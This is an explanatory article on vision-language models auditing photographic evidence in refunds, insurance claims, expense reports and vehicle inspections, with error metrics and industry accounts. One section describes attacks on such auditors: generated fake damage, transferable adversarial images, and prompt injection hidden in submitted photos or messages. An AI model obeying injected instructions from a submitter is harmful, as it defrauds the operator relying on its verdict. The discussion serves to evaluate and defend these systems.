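# Can Vision-Language Models Audit Evidence from People Trying to Fool Them?

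## What would it mean for a model to audit evidence?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Insurers, shops and inspectors have begun using these models to decide whether a photograph or document supports its sender's claim, a job people used to do. The auditor is the person or model that makes this decision. The submitter is the person who sends the evidence and gains if the auditor accepts the claim. Auditing is hard mainly because the submitter also chooses the evidence.

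A customer buys a phone online. Two days after delivery, the customer sends the shop a photo of a phone with a cracked screen, says it arrived that way, and asks for a refund. Some shops would pay without asking for the phone back. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 29 people who handle such disputes for merchants and platforms, describes these "refund-only" policies. They leave the shop with little to go on except the picture and the buyer's account. Most buyers who ask for a refund are honest. About 9% of US retail returns in 2025 were fraudulent, according to industry figures in Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*.

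### Three questions about one photograph

The shop needs to know what the picture shows, whether it is authentic (a camera took it and nobody altered it afterwards), and whether it supports this claim about this phone at this time. An auditor can get any two of these right and still reach the wrong verdict.

Suppose the phone did arrive cracked and the customer photographed it. If the model describes the crack as a reflection, the shop refuses a valid claim, even though the photograph is authentic and relevant. Such errors are common even when nobody is cheating. In *RealityBench*, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models whether computer-rendered photographs of solar installations and car repairs were adequate proof of work. In the three settings where they could trace the mistakes, most wrong rejections came from misreading the scene, and few from misunderstanding the requirement.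 The models judged 75% of upright tape measures to be tilted. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) reports a related weakness in car insurance claims, where a model can handle the vocabulary of damage well and still be unreliable about where the damage is in the picture.

Now suppose the phone arrived intact, and the customer photographed it and used an image generator to add a crack. The model correctly reports that the photograph shows a crack. The phone is the right one and the date fits, so the photograph would be sufficient evidence if it were authentic.

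In the remaining case, the crack is real and the photograph is unedited, but the phone belongs to a friend, or the customer dropped it a week after delivery. A perfect detector of generated images would correctly pass this picture. The people Zhang, He and colleagues interviewed had seen similar claims from buyers who tore holes in clothing or broke mirrors on purpose and then photographed the damage. A link between the picture and the object helps here, where closer study of the pixels does not, and some trades include one in their photographs. In one *RealityBench* scene, a repair shop writes the car's identification number on a board and photographs the board with the car.

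Accountants make a similar division. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires evidence to be both relevant to the assertion and reliable. Reliability depends on the source and the circumstances. Evidence is more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original rather than a digitised copy. A refund photograph is weak on all three counts. Under the standard, auditors need not be experts in document authentication, but they must do more work when something suggests that a document may not be genuine. The standard also holds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and the same applies when a customer offers five photographs instead of one.

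Lawyers use "authentic" more broadly. Rule 901(a), in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item "is what the proponent claims it is". By that definition, an unedited photograph of a friend's phone is not authentic if it is presented as a photograph of the phone the shop sold. The narrower sense, a camera image that nobody altered, is more useful here because it separates whether the image was altered from whether the claim about it is true. Software that checks for alterations often has no information about the claim.

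### From photograph to verdict

Before the model receives anything, the shop's software combines the image, the customer's message and an instruction saying what to decide into a request. *CyberJurors* (2026), a simulation of online shopping disputes, publishes one such instruction. The instruction supplies a summary of the case, the product information, the evidence and any description attached to the evidence. It asks for a list of visual findings, the strength of the support and whether the evidence is sufficient. The customer cannot edit the instruction, but their pictures and words go into it.

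**Resizing.** Large images are first scaled down. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, gives a limit of 2,576 pixels on the long edge for recent models and 1,568 for older ones. On the older models, a photograph of 3840 × 2160 pixels shrinks to 1456 × 819, about one seventh of the original pixels. This may erase a hairline crack or the ragged edge of a pasted one. Operators can often choose how much detail to keep. Google's *Vision understanding* describes a budget of between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens per image, and a low budget means a smaller picture. The submitter influences this stage through the size, sharpness and compression of the file.

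A camera normally writes the device and the time of capture into the image file as metadata, which some of the merchants and platform workers in the Chinese interviews check. According to Anthropic, Claude does not receive any metadata from images, and OpenAI states that its models do not process metadata or original file names. If the shop wants the model to consider the capture date, other software has to extract it and add it to the request as text.

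**Image encoder.** The next component cuts the resized picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook, explains that the encoder then refines each list using the others, so that a patch of dark line can register as part of a crack across a screen. The results are called visual tokens, and the rest of the model uses them to process the image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, 4,096 in all, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels. The submitter controls every pixel that enters the encoder, and small changes in pixels can produce large changes in the tokens.

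**Language model.** A further component, the projector, converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The software joins them to the text tokens of the request, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026) sets out the standard formula. If V stands for the visual tokens, T for the text tokens and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer Y, then

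p(Y | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, T, y₁, y₂) × …

Every word of the verdict depends on all of V and T. V comes from the customer, and T mixes the shop's instruction with the customer's message. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the operator, here the shop, but nothing in the formula enforces a boundary between the shop's instruction and the customer's message.

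**Verdict.** The shop's software still has to turn the model's answer into a decision. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, distinguish three methods in current use. The software can use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as a score. It can ask many narrow questions (is there a crack? is this the right model of phone?) and combine the answers. Or it can ask for a rating, with or without reasons. The submitter cannot change the method or the threshold for payment, but does learn something from the outcome of a claim.

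A model's written explanation is weaker evidence of careful inspection than it seems. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked four models to label photographs typical of civil disputes as real or generated and explain each answer. When GPT-5.1 labelled a picture real, 96% of its explanations used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible artefacts and named no specific feature of the image, compared with 14% for human participants.

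### Four kinds of attack

The easiest way to cheat with a picture is probably to **fabricate the evidence**, either by generating a whole photograph or by editing damage into a real one. The submitter needs an image generator and a description of the damage, but no knowledge of the auditor. One merchant told Zhang, He and colleagues that with AI tools "everyone can just give an instruction". This attack targets authenticity, and the other two questions still have plausible answers. In the *FraudBench* tests (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models missed most of the faked damage.

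A submitter can also **alter what the model perceives**. An adversarial example is an image with slight changes that a person won't notice but that make the encoder produce tokens belonging to a different picture. Making one takes more technical skill than fabrication, but the attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes images built against publicly available encoders that also worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An attack that works on a model other than the one it was built against is said to transfer. The drawback for refund fraud is that a person who opens the file will see an undamaged phone. But that person may attribute the payment to an ordinary mistake by the model, and the paper lists this deniability among the attacker's aims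 in commercial fraud.

The submitter can also **insert instructions**. In a prompt injection, the submitted material contains text that the model follows as if the operator had written it. The text may be in the photograph, a document or the covering message, so the submitter needs no skill with images. This attack can bypass all three audit questions, because the model may return the verdict the submitter wants whatever the picture shows. It differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to break its own safety rules, because approving a refund doesn't break any.

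The last option is to **send genuine but misleading material**: someone else's broken phone, an old photograph, damage that the customer caused, or a view that leaves out the part that matters. It requires a damaged object or a real picture of one, but no software. In some ways it is the hardest attack to answer, since the model can describe the picture correctly, a forensic tool can correctly detect no editing, and the claim is still false. The auditor has to get the missing facts from other sources, such as delivery records, serial numbers or other shops. Submitters can also combine these methods. One merchant in the interviews found the same manipulated photograph in claims against four shops, and comparing the claims would expose that fraud even if no one could tell the photograph was fake.

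### Counting the errors

An auditor can accept fake evidence or reject genuine evidence, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The counts below, invented for illustration, are for an auditor that receives 1,000 photographs, 100 of them fake.

| | Flagged as fake | Accepted as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake photographs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Genuine photographs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

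The detection rate is the share of fake evidence that the auditor flags, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The genuine-pass rate is the share of genuine evidence that it accepts, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Technical papers call these the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate. Some papers, including *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), instead give a false-positive rate, which is 100% minus the genuine-pass rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the genuine-pass rate, here 0.675, and guessing gives 0.5. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are fraudulent, here 10% if every fake photograph comes with a false claim and every genuine one with a true claim.

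Plain accuracy for this auditor is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. An auditor that accepted every photograph would score 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, which shows that it does not distinguish the photographs it should accept from those it should reject.

Accuracy can also be misleading when a test set consists mostly of fakes. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of detection tools in which 79% of the images are fake, one vision-language model reached 71% accuracy even though it flagged all 21 genuine images as fake. Its balanced accuracy works out to about 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

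Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missed fakes and false accusations, but a shop may consider one worse than the other. The *FraudBench* project page lists direct financial loss as the result of missing a fake and a severe crisis of trust as the result of accusing an honest customer. A shop therefore needs to see the two error rates separately to choose a threshold.

### Why ordinary images are a poor test

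A test score is an average over the images the researchers collected. When Perrault and colleagues rendered their scenes, they randomly gave 15% of the photographs misplaced focus and another 15% hand shake, which is a sensible imitation of a hurried worker on a roof. A dishonest submitter can choose which photographs to send, so an error that a model makes on one in fifty ordinary photographs can occur on every photograph that person sends.

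The experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how much a submitter's choice of image generator can matter. They paired 200 real evidence photographs with 1,200 synthetic versions, 200 from each of six generators. Averaged over the six, the four models detected 44% of the fakes, but the rate ranged from 98% for the easiest generator to 6% for the hardest. A submitter who knows which generator works best would therefore face a detection rate of 6%, not 44%. Detection varied about half as much with the type of evidence as with the generator, so a cheat had more to gain from choosing the generator.

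A genuine-pass rate measured on ordinary pictures should carry over fairly well to a shop whose customers send similar ones, because honest customers don't choose their photographs to defeat the auditor. All four models in that experiment accepted every real photograph, which is useful to know for a shop that worries about insulting its customers. The detection rate carries over much less well, because it depends on what cheats do next. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that an attacker can probably test altered images in private, through a developer account for example, and send only one that works, so they treat the attack success rates in their experiments as lower bounds.

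## Where do models already check claims, refunds and expenses?

Insurers, online marketplaces and employers already let software settle some small claims with no person involved. They publish a good deal about its speed, but none of the company accounts below includes a detection rate or a genuine-pass rate, so outsiders can't tell how often it pays false claims or rejects true ones.

### Several programs under one name

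Companies tend to call all of their claims software "AI", although the programs do different jobs. Text-recognition software turns a photographed receipt into words and numbers that other software can compare with a policy. Damage-estimation software, which motor insurers used before vision-language models arrived, uses photographs of a car to list the damaged parts and estimate the repair cost. It generally doesn't check whether the photographs are genuine. Specialised detectors are models trained only to tell generated or edited images from camera images.

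A vision-language model can attempt all of these jobs, since the operator can ask it any question about any picture. This makes company statements hard to interpret. An insurer that "uses AI on claims photographs" may have a program that estimates repair costs, a program that looks for fakes, or a general model used for both. An error rate for one wouldn't apply to the others. Surveys don't clearly separate these systems either. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), 300 US claims managers and executives described how their companies detect faked media. Some 65% reported AI detection tools from outside vendors, and 58% reported "general consumer AI image-detection tools", which could mean a public detection website or an ordinary chatbot.

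Insurers are moving towards using general models. In January 2026 the German insurer Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic to build AI that supports human decisions. The announcement's examples include a voice assistant for roadside help and automatic payment of vets' invoices, which Allianz already had, so they don't show Anthropic's models judging evidence.

### From a damaged car or kitchen to a payout

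A motor or home claim now often starts in an app. Lemonade, a US insurer that sells home, car and pet cover, describes its process in its annual report, the *2025 Form 10-K*. The customer chats with a bot called AI Jim, which took 96% of first reports of loss at the end of 2025. The customer supplies receipts, notes on where and when they bought the item and sometimes a police report, records a video explaining the claim, and enters bank details. AI Jim can then pay the claim, decline it, or pass it to an employee if the bot lacks the authority to settle it or the claim raises concerns. A separate program, Forensic Graph, searches for fraud in customers' behaviour and in links between signals, so the company doesn't depend on the submitted evidence alone.

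The type of loss partly determines whether a person reviews a claim. Lemonade pays many simple theft claims and standard pet claims almost instantly. In many other cases an employee also reviews the incident before approval, and some property damage and liability claims take longer. A photograph of a flooded kitchen is therefore probably more likely to reach a person than a vet's bill. An insurer with damage-estimation software would use it at this stage to propose a repair cost. At Allianz, the Insurance Copilot tool flags things that a claims handler might miss, and the handler verifies the information and decides on cover and payment.

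A person who handles a claim may still not check the picture for signs of forgery. In the Verisk survey, 44% of claims professionals said their companies relied on manual review to detect faked media, and half of those, about 22% of all respondents, said it covered every submission. Most of the other half said their companies manually reviewed only suspicious or high-risk submissions, which software or a handler's first impression has to identify.

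A claims handler who doubts a photograph can ask for more evidence. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, lists photographs from several angles with an object for scale, the original image file, a live video call in which the handler directs the camera, and a visit. If the photograph is fake, the insurer still has to decide what to do about any real damage. Most US property policies allow the insurer to void the whole policy over an intentional lie about a material fact. According to Debevoise, insurers that lack firm proof of deception often still pay the undisputed part of the claim. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reports rejecting entire home claims after finding that they were exaggerated.

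### What insurers let the software decide alone

Allianz gives an unusually detailed account of one automated home claim in Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. A storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, and the owner claims A$250 for spoiled food. Seven programs, which Allianz calls agents, then share the work:

- a planner starts the process, and a "cyber" agent watches over data security;
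- a coverage agent checks that the policy covers the loss;
- a weather agent checks that a weather event matches the claim;
- a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud;
- a payout agent works out the sum;
- an audit agent summarises the other agents' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

The process takes less than five minutes from the filing of the claim to the employee's review. The weather check is the most relevant to a dishonest claim, because the owner has no control over the weather record. Under their standards, accountants prefer this kind of independent evidence. But the check can't establish what was in the refrigerator, so an owner who did lose power could still invent the contents. Allianz's account doesn't mention photographs.

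Allianz has a more fully automated system for pet insurance claims in Germany. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes how customers upload invoices, text recognition extracts the information, and AI models validate fields such as the invoice date and policy number and compare them with the policy data. Uncertain cases go to employees. The table compares these systems with Lemonade's.

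| System | What the software may do alone | Limit on the sum | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade, all its claims | Pay or decline | None given | About 55% of claims automated at the end of 2025 |
| Allianz, pet insurance in Germany | Process a claim from invoice to payment | None given | 49.7% of claims fully automated in 2025; simple claims paid within hours |
| Allianz, spoiled food in Australia | Check the claim and recommend a payout | A$500 | 80% less time to process and settle a claim |

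Both percentages count claims, not money, and small claims are the easiest to automate, so the software's share of the money may be much lower. Lemonade's share also seems to have stopped growing for now, since a company executive already put it at 55% in March 2025, in Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (2025). The company has a strong financial reason to keep automating. Greater efficiency cut the cost of handling a pet claim from $65 to $14, according to its 10-K.

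Allianz's statements about the Australian system don't quite agree. In the account of the Adelaide claim, an executive says that "payout decisions are never automated". In the other account, Allianz says only that possible rejections go to experienced handlers. The old processing time is four days or more in one account and around seven days in the other. In April 2026, nine months after the launch, Allianz Australia (2026) described the system as "piloted" and as having the "potential" to reduce processing times. The 80% figure is best read as an early result from a small type of claim.

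Allianz uses internal dashboards to compare the software's outputs with the final outcomes of claims, but it hasn't published the comparison. Even if it did, the figures would leave out fraud that nobody noticed, because when the software approves a false claim and the company pays it, the output and the outcome match.

Public benchmarks provide some measurements, but not of these systems. An early one, *INS-MMBench* (2024), tested vision-language models on insurance tasks with genuine images. Later, *FraudBench* and the experiment by Tan and colleagues added faked evidence, and *RealityBench* used harder questions. A model that scores well on genuine images may still miss a fake dent.

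### An online refund

Refunds involve smaller sums than most insurance claims and are often decided faster. The best evidence on how they work comes from Zhang and colleagues, who interviewed 29 people in Chinese e-commerce. Seventeen were merchants and 13 were platform workers, with one person counted in both groups. The interviews don't measure how common fraud is, and they cover only one side of each dispute because the researchers did not interview buyers who had cheated.

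A buyer who wants a refund opens a chat and describes the fault, usually with a photograph. The merchant's staff or a chatbot answers. The platform's software monitors the conversation, and certain keywords can trigger it to approve the refund before the merchant has said much. One merchant complained that this could happen after a single exchange, sometimes without the merchant knowing. A platform worker had seen refunds go through automatically "with just two pictures".

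The refund amount matters most when it is small. One platform worker said the platform approves nearly all refund-only requests up to 20 RMB (about US$3) and books them as an internal loss. Another thought software shouldn't settle refund-only requests at all, because they are a sign of possible abuse. The buyer's record also matters. A merchant said a normal account gets its first few refunds directly.

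Platform workers handle a claim when the buyer rejects the software's offers, the goods are expensive or the account has a history of frequent refunds. For large sums, one platform worker consults two colleagues before deciding. Approval is easier than refusal, because a worker who considers the evidence invalid needs a supervisor to agree, while a claim is approved by default if the worker finds no fault in it. After the platform has paid and closed the case, merchants find it very hard to recover the money, even if the returned item shows that the claim was false.

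The software in this process may not examine the photograph at all. One platform worker said the platform's chatbots work from text templates and can't analyse images. Another said a bot might mistake a generated image for evidence of a real quality problem. They may have been describing different platforms, but a fake would get through in both cases.

Workers and merchants mostly have to improvise when they check a photograph. They enlarge it in Photoshop, read its metadata, search for earlier copies online or ask other merchants in a group chat to judge it. Some also put it into general AI tools. "We can only use AI to detect AI," one merchant said, adding that the result never felt convincing. Another merchant's detection tool mainly looked for watermarks, which doesn't help with an image that has none. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of these checks, so their only evidence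 about the tools is the merchants' distrust.

Merchants can also ask the buyer for more evidence. Several interviewees thought this worked when the buyer cooperated. A platform worker said people who fake one picture usually can't produce more pictures and videos that match it. But one merchant said most buyers decline to send an unboxing video, and other merchants are told that the buyer has thrown the item away or never took a photo. Merchants can't force buyers to answer, and pressing them risks a bad review. A refusal is also weak evidence of fraud, because an honest buyer may well have thrown out a mouldy durian. Some merchants instead offer a return or an exchange and become suspicious if the buyer only wants money, though this test works somewhat better for a phone case than for fruit.

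A merchant who could prove the fraud might still choose not to. Twelve of the 17 merchants said that assembling evidence was far more burdensome for them than making a claim was for the buyer. One earns about 1 RMB on an order of fruit, so the labour of reporting one buyer to the market regulator would use up the profit on many orders. Another films every shipment because the platform accepts only very strong proof. Merchants also have a reason to pay because a bad review can cost more than several lost sales.

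Suppose that one in ten claims for 20 RMB is false and that a perfect check would stop all the false ones. The check would save an average of 2 RMB per claim, so it is worth running only if it costs less than that. A few minutes of a person's time costs more, but a model query may cost less, which helps to explain why platforms automate these decisions even when the software is unreliable.

Platforms outside China also have refund-only rules. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 e-commerce platforms, including Amazon, eBay and Walmart, and found that all of them sometimes refund buyers without requiring a return. They list price as the criterion for five of the platforms, including Amazon. They caution that their other findings may not apply to Western platforms, which have different policies and systems.

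### An expense report

An employee photographs a receipt and uploads it to an expense program, which uses text recognition to extract the merchant, date and amount. The program compares these with the employer's spending rules and, if the employee paid with a company card, with the card record. Depending on the employer's settings, it may approve a small expense that passes these checks and send exceptions to a manager or the finance department. The card record is an independent check, like the weather record in the Australian claim, because the employee can't edit it. A cash expense has no such record, so the receipt may be the only evidence.

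Generated receipts weaken the manager's check more than the software's. A manager mainly judges whether a receipt looks normal, and image generators are good at making normal-looking receipts. PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses* quotes an executive at SAP Concur, a large expense platform, who tells customers "Do not trust your eyes". Expense software companies have responded with automated checks for fakes. They publish how many fakes the software caught, but not how many it missed or how many honest receipts it flagged.

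### How much fraud uses generated images?

In 2025, Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million, or roughly £12,700 each. The company calls this a record, but the total includes Direct Line, an insurer it bought in July 2025, for the first time, so comparing it with earlier totals would be misleading. Aviva doesn't report claims with generated images separately, but it says that a "growing number" of claims come with generated images or manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, where people have fabricated accident scenes and damage.

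Much of the other fraud Aviva describes has little to do with image generators. Motor fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims for repairs, hire cars and injuries. Detected home insurance fraud rose by 15%, excluding Direct Line, and customers often overstate the damage in otherwise legitimate claims.

The figures on expense receipts come from companies that sell the detection software. *Expenses fraud* (2025), by the British accountancy body ICAEW, takes them from an October 2025 Financial Times report. AppZen, an expense software company, said that fake AI receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, compared with none in 2024. This is a share of known frauds, not of all receipts, and part of the rise may come from better detection. Ramp, a financial technology company, said that its software had flagged more than $1 million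 in fraudulent invoices within 90 days, but that total may include invoices forged without AI.

Surveys measure opinions and experience. In one by the expense company Medius, reported by PYMNTS, around 30% of British and American finance professionals said they had noticed more falsified receipts since OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. The Verisk study is larger, but Verisk also has an interest in the results because it sells anti-fraud products to insurers. Besides the 300 claims professionals, it surveyed 1,000 US consumers between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these consumers, 36% said there was at least some chance they would slightly alter a photograph or document to help a claim, even if it broke the insurer's rules. The share was 55% among Gen Z and 12% among baby boomers.

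The same survey suggests that fewer than a third of customers are ready to fake damage. While 52% of consumers found it acceptable to adjust the brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, only 15% accepted exaggerating the damage, and 13% accepted creating a photograph of damage that never happened. People may also act differently from their survey answers when they have a claim to make. Still, if even a small part of that 13% acted on it, that would be a lot of people.

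Among the claims professionals, 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents at least once, though this doesn't show how often it happens. Two thirds believed such fraud goes undetected often or very often, but they were guessing about cases they hadn't seen. Their confidence in their own companies is more informative. 58% were very confident that their companies could detect edits to real photographs or videos, and only 32% were very confident about deepfakes.

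SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, from another company that sells fraud detection, opens its discussion of generated images with an estimate that insurance fraud costs US consumers $308.6 billion a year. This is the largest figure in circulation but the least relevant, because it covers all insurance fraud, and faked pictures could account for only a tiny fraction of it.

In November 2025 the Insurance Council of Australia announced a national fraud detection platform, which it is building with the technology companies Shift Technology and EXL. According to *ICA to build national insurance fraud detection platform* (San Jose, 2025), development was due to begin in early 2026, starting with motor claims. Insurers would share patterns of fraud, receive alerts in real time and run joint investigations. ITIJ's *Australia's insurers unite, launch national AI-powered fraud detection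 platform* lists similar schemes in the UK, France, Canada and Hong Kong. In the United States, only 27% of the professionals in the Verisk survey called such sharing among insurers strong and highly effective.

Doctored photographs are part of the reason for the Australian effort. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that insurers there say their defences haven't kept pace. But the head of the council's counter-fraud division considers a simpler trick more pressing. In Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls*, he describes organised criminals, "not particularly sophisticated", who submit the same vehicles and the same damage photographs to one insurer after another. An insurer that sees only its own claims can't notice the repetition, but a shared system could. The same is true of the photograph that turned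 up in claims against four Chinese shops.

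## How are models used in inspections, and who holds the camera?

Criminals can send the same damage photographs to several insurers partly because insurers let claimants supply their own. An inspecting body can also let the inspected party take the photographs, but it can instead hire someone to take them or use a camera it controls.

Even without editing software, people can mislead an auditor in at least five ways. They can choose an angle that hides a problem (framing), hold back a picture (omission), arrange the scene beforehand (staging), show a different object or reuse an old picture (substitution), or exploit when the picture was taken (timing). The table shows who can do each.

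| | Inspected party takes the pictures | Hired third party takes them | Inspecting body controls the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Inspected party | Third party | Inspecting body |
| Omission | Inspected party | Third party | Inspecting body |
| Staging | Inspected party | Inspected party before the visit, or third party | Inspected party, before the camera arrives |
| Substitution | Inspected party | Third party, by reusing pictures | Inspected party, by swapping the object; inspecting body, by using the wrong picture |
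| Timing | Inspected party | Both | Both |

When someone else takes the photos, the inspected party loses most of its ways to fake evidence, but the photographer gains several of them. No matter who holds the camera, the inspected party can still stage the scene, because it has the car or the roof before anyone photographs it.

### The worker or driver takes the pictures

Solar installers photograph their own work to prove that they did it properly. Perrault and colleagues, whose *RealityBench* imitates such photographs, report that one job may produce thousands of them. They say a reviewer gives a single verdict on the whole set, under business pressure and often with help from a vision-language model.

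The best of the 26 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached an F1 score of 0.61 at judging whether a photograph was adequate. F1 combines precision (P), the share of accepted photographs that were adequate, with recall (R), the share of adequate photographs that the model accepted. The formula is 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect score is 1. The model did about as well as a single human rater who had no part in designing the scoring and who reached 0.59. Judging the whole set cost $30 with the model, compared with an estimated $11 to $165 for a human. Both scores are low partly because people disagree about what makes a photograph adequate.

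The models had trouble with some details that inspectors care about. On average they scored 0.57 out of 1 at telling whether a wire touched the roof. Inspectors use tape measures to check clearances, but the models read one to within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time on average, and the best models managed 36%.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to hide anything. Perrault and colleagues found that 63% of the wrong rejections of roof-attachment photographs included a false report that a bolt or its metal flashing was missing. But both parts were present in every photograph they used for that calculation, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would fail to notice that an installer had left out a bolt.

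A dishonest installer may be able to cheat even if the model makes no mistakes. The installer has to photograph every attachment, but properly fitted bolts look much alike, so a photo of one could be passed off as a photo of another. The reviewer therefore needs something that ties each picture to its place on the roof. Repair shops tie their photos to a car with a board showing its identification number, which works only if the model can read the number. The models averaged 0.59 on that 17-character number, although Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.89.

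Some car insurers have an earlier picture to compare with the driver's. WardsAuto describes Click-Ins, a company whose software documents a car's condition before or when the insurer issues the policy. After an accident, the company sends the driver a link to upload photographs of the damage. The earlier record makes it harder to claim for an old dent, but the driver still chooses the angles. *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance* (2024), an early test of this kind of comparison with a vision-language model, gave OpenAI's GPT-4V photographs of a car before and after an accident and asked whether they matched, which is a check for substitution.

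Fast claims processing leaves little time for anyone to make such checks or ask for another angle. Verisk's *Intelligent Vehicle Inspection* product page promises a decision between repair and total loss within 60 seconds of a self-service assessment. A driver whose car is a total loss can accept an offer and finish the process in under 20 minutes.

### A hired professional takes them

An insurer can instead send an appraiser, who in theory has nothing to gain from an inflated claim. Verisk (2025) reports that it helped an insurer investigate one appraiser's claims and found that he had submitted 170 duplicate photographs over two years. The insurer had paid more than $1 million on the affected claims.

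That sum is the total paid on the claims. The amount lost to fraud may be much smaller, because some policyholders may have had real damage that the appraiser never went to see. Verisk says that adjusters, contractors and body shops reuse pictures either to inflate bills or to cut corners on estimates, but it doesn't say which this appraiser was doing. The difference matters to customers, because an appraiser who skips visits could underestimate the damage as easily as exaggerate it.

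A model that judged these claims one at a time would probably have missed the pattern, because a reused photograph can be unedited and these came from a professional whom the insurer had reason to trust. Auditing standards favour evidence from independent sources, but this appraiser was only nominally independent. Comparing photographs across claims can expose the repetition. Verisk sells a service that checks them against a shared collection, so it has a commercial reason to tell the appraiser's story. Verisk's *The Democratization of Fraud* puts the collection at more than 600 million images from participating companies.

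### The inspecting body controls the camera

Since autumn 2024 the rental company Hertz has installed drive-through scanners from the Israeli company UVeye at US airports. Cameras photograph the tyres, bodywork and underside of a passing car, and a deep-learning program searches the pictures for damage. This is a narrower job than a vision-language model can attempt. According to Vision Systems Design's *From Clipboards to Cameras* (2025), human inspectors took 7 to 20 minutes per car and their results were inconsistent.

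The roles are reversed here. Hertz is the submitter, and the renter needs protection from a false claim. Hertz supplies the evidence, runs the software that judges it and collects the money if the software finds a dent.

Hertz's published figures don't show how often its damage charges are correct. By August 2025 the company had scanned more than 675,000 vehicles, and over 97% had no billable damage, according to Mexico Business News' *Hertz Uses AI for Car Checks Amid Scrutiny and Disputes*. The scanners therefore found billable damage on up to about 20,000 vehicles, and some of those findings may have been wrong. UVeye claims 96% accuracy, but its announcement doesn't explain how that figure was calculated, as Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* (2026) points out. If the figure counts whole cars, it isn't impressive, because a program that never flagged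 anything would match the scanners' own results for more than 97% of Hertz's vehicles.

The disputes are better documented. Blumenthal (2025), a US senator, wrote to Hertz about a renter it had charged $195 for a dent that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had seen. The repair was $80 and the fees were $115, and Hertz offered to accept $130 if the renter paid within a day. Another renter, charged $440 for a scuff, got inadequate help from a chatbot. He emailed the company, which promised an answer within ten business days, but its discount for quick payment expired after seven days. Blumenthal also noted that UVeye reportedly advertises finding five times as much damage as manual checks. That could mean employees miss a lot of damage, the scanners raise false alarms, or both. He asked Hertz for its accuracy rate and the number of appeals, which would help to settle which explanation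 is right.

In August 2025 Hertz was apparently the only US rental company that billed customers without human review, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence for Car Rental Damage Assessments* (2025). Sixt also uses scanners, but it promises in *Car Gate* that trained staff confirm any new damage before the company makes a claim.

That review has failed at least twice. Ismail (2025), in *It's Not Just Hertz*, reports that Sixt billed one renter $605.82 for a scuffed wheel and sent as proof a photograph dated the day the renter collected the car. Another renter returned a car on a stormy day and noticed that it was completely dry in Sixt's pictures. Those pictures also came from the first scan, and one was marked "exit". Sixt dropped both claims after the renters complained. Both had the dated photographs they needed to win. A third customer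 received no photographs of the alleged $706 damage, according to The Washington Times (2025). A collection agency called several times a day until the customer complained to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, and Sixt dropped the claim.

The rental industry first openly discussed the subject at a trade show in May 2026. *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* (Romjue, 2026) calls the previous year's complaints a public relations setback.

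Insurers also control the camera when they photograph roofs from aircraft, drones or satellites. The homeowner can't choose the angle or send an old picture, but the insurer can still rely on an outdated one. In the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026), the state's insurance commissioner warns of images that are vague, outdated or of the wrong building. Tennessee treats it as an unfair practice to deny a claim solely on unclear images that don't reflect the property's current condition. Insurers must give policyholders copies of any aerial images behind a denial or settlement offer, and should let them dispute the images.

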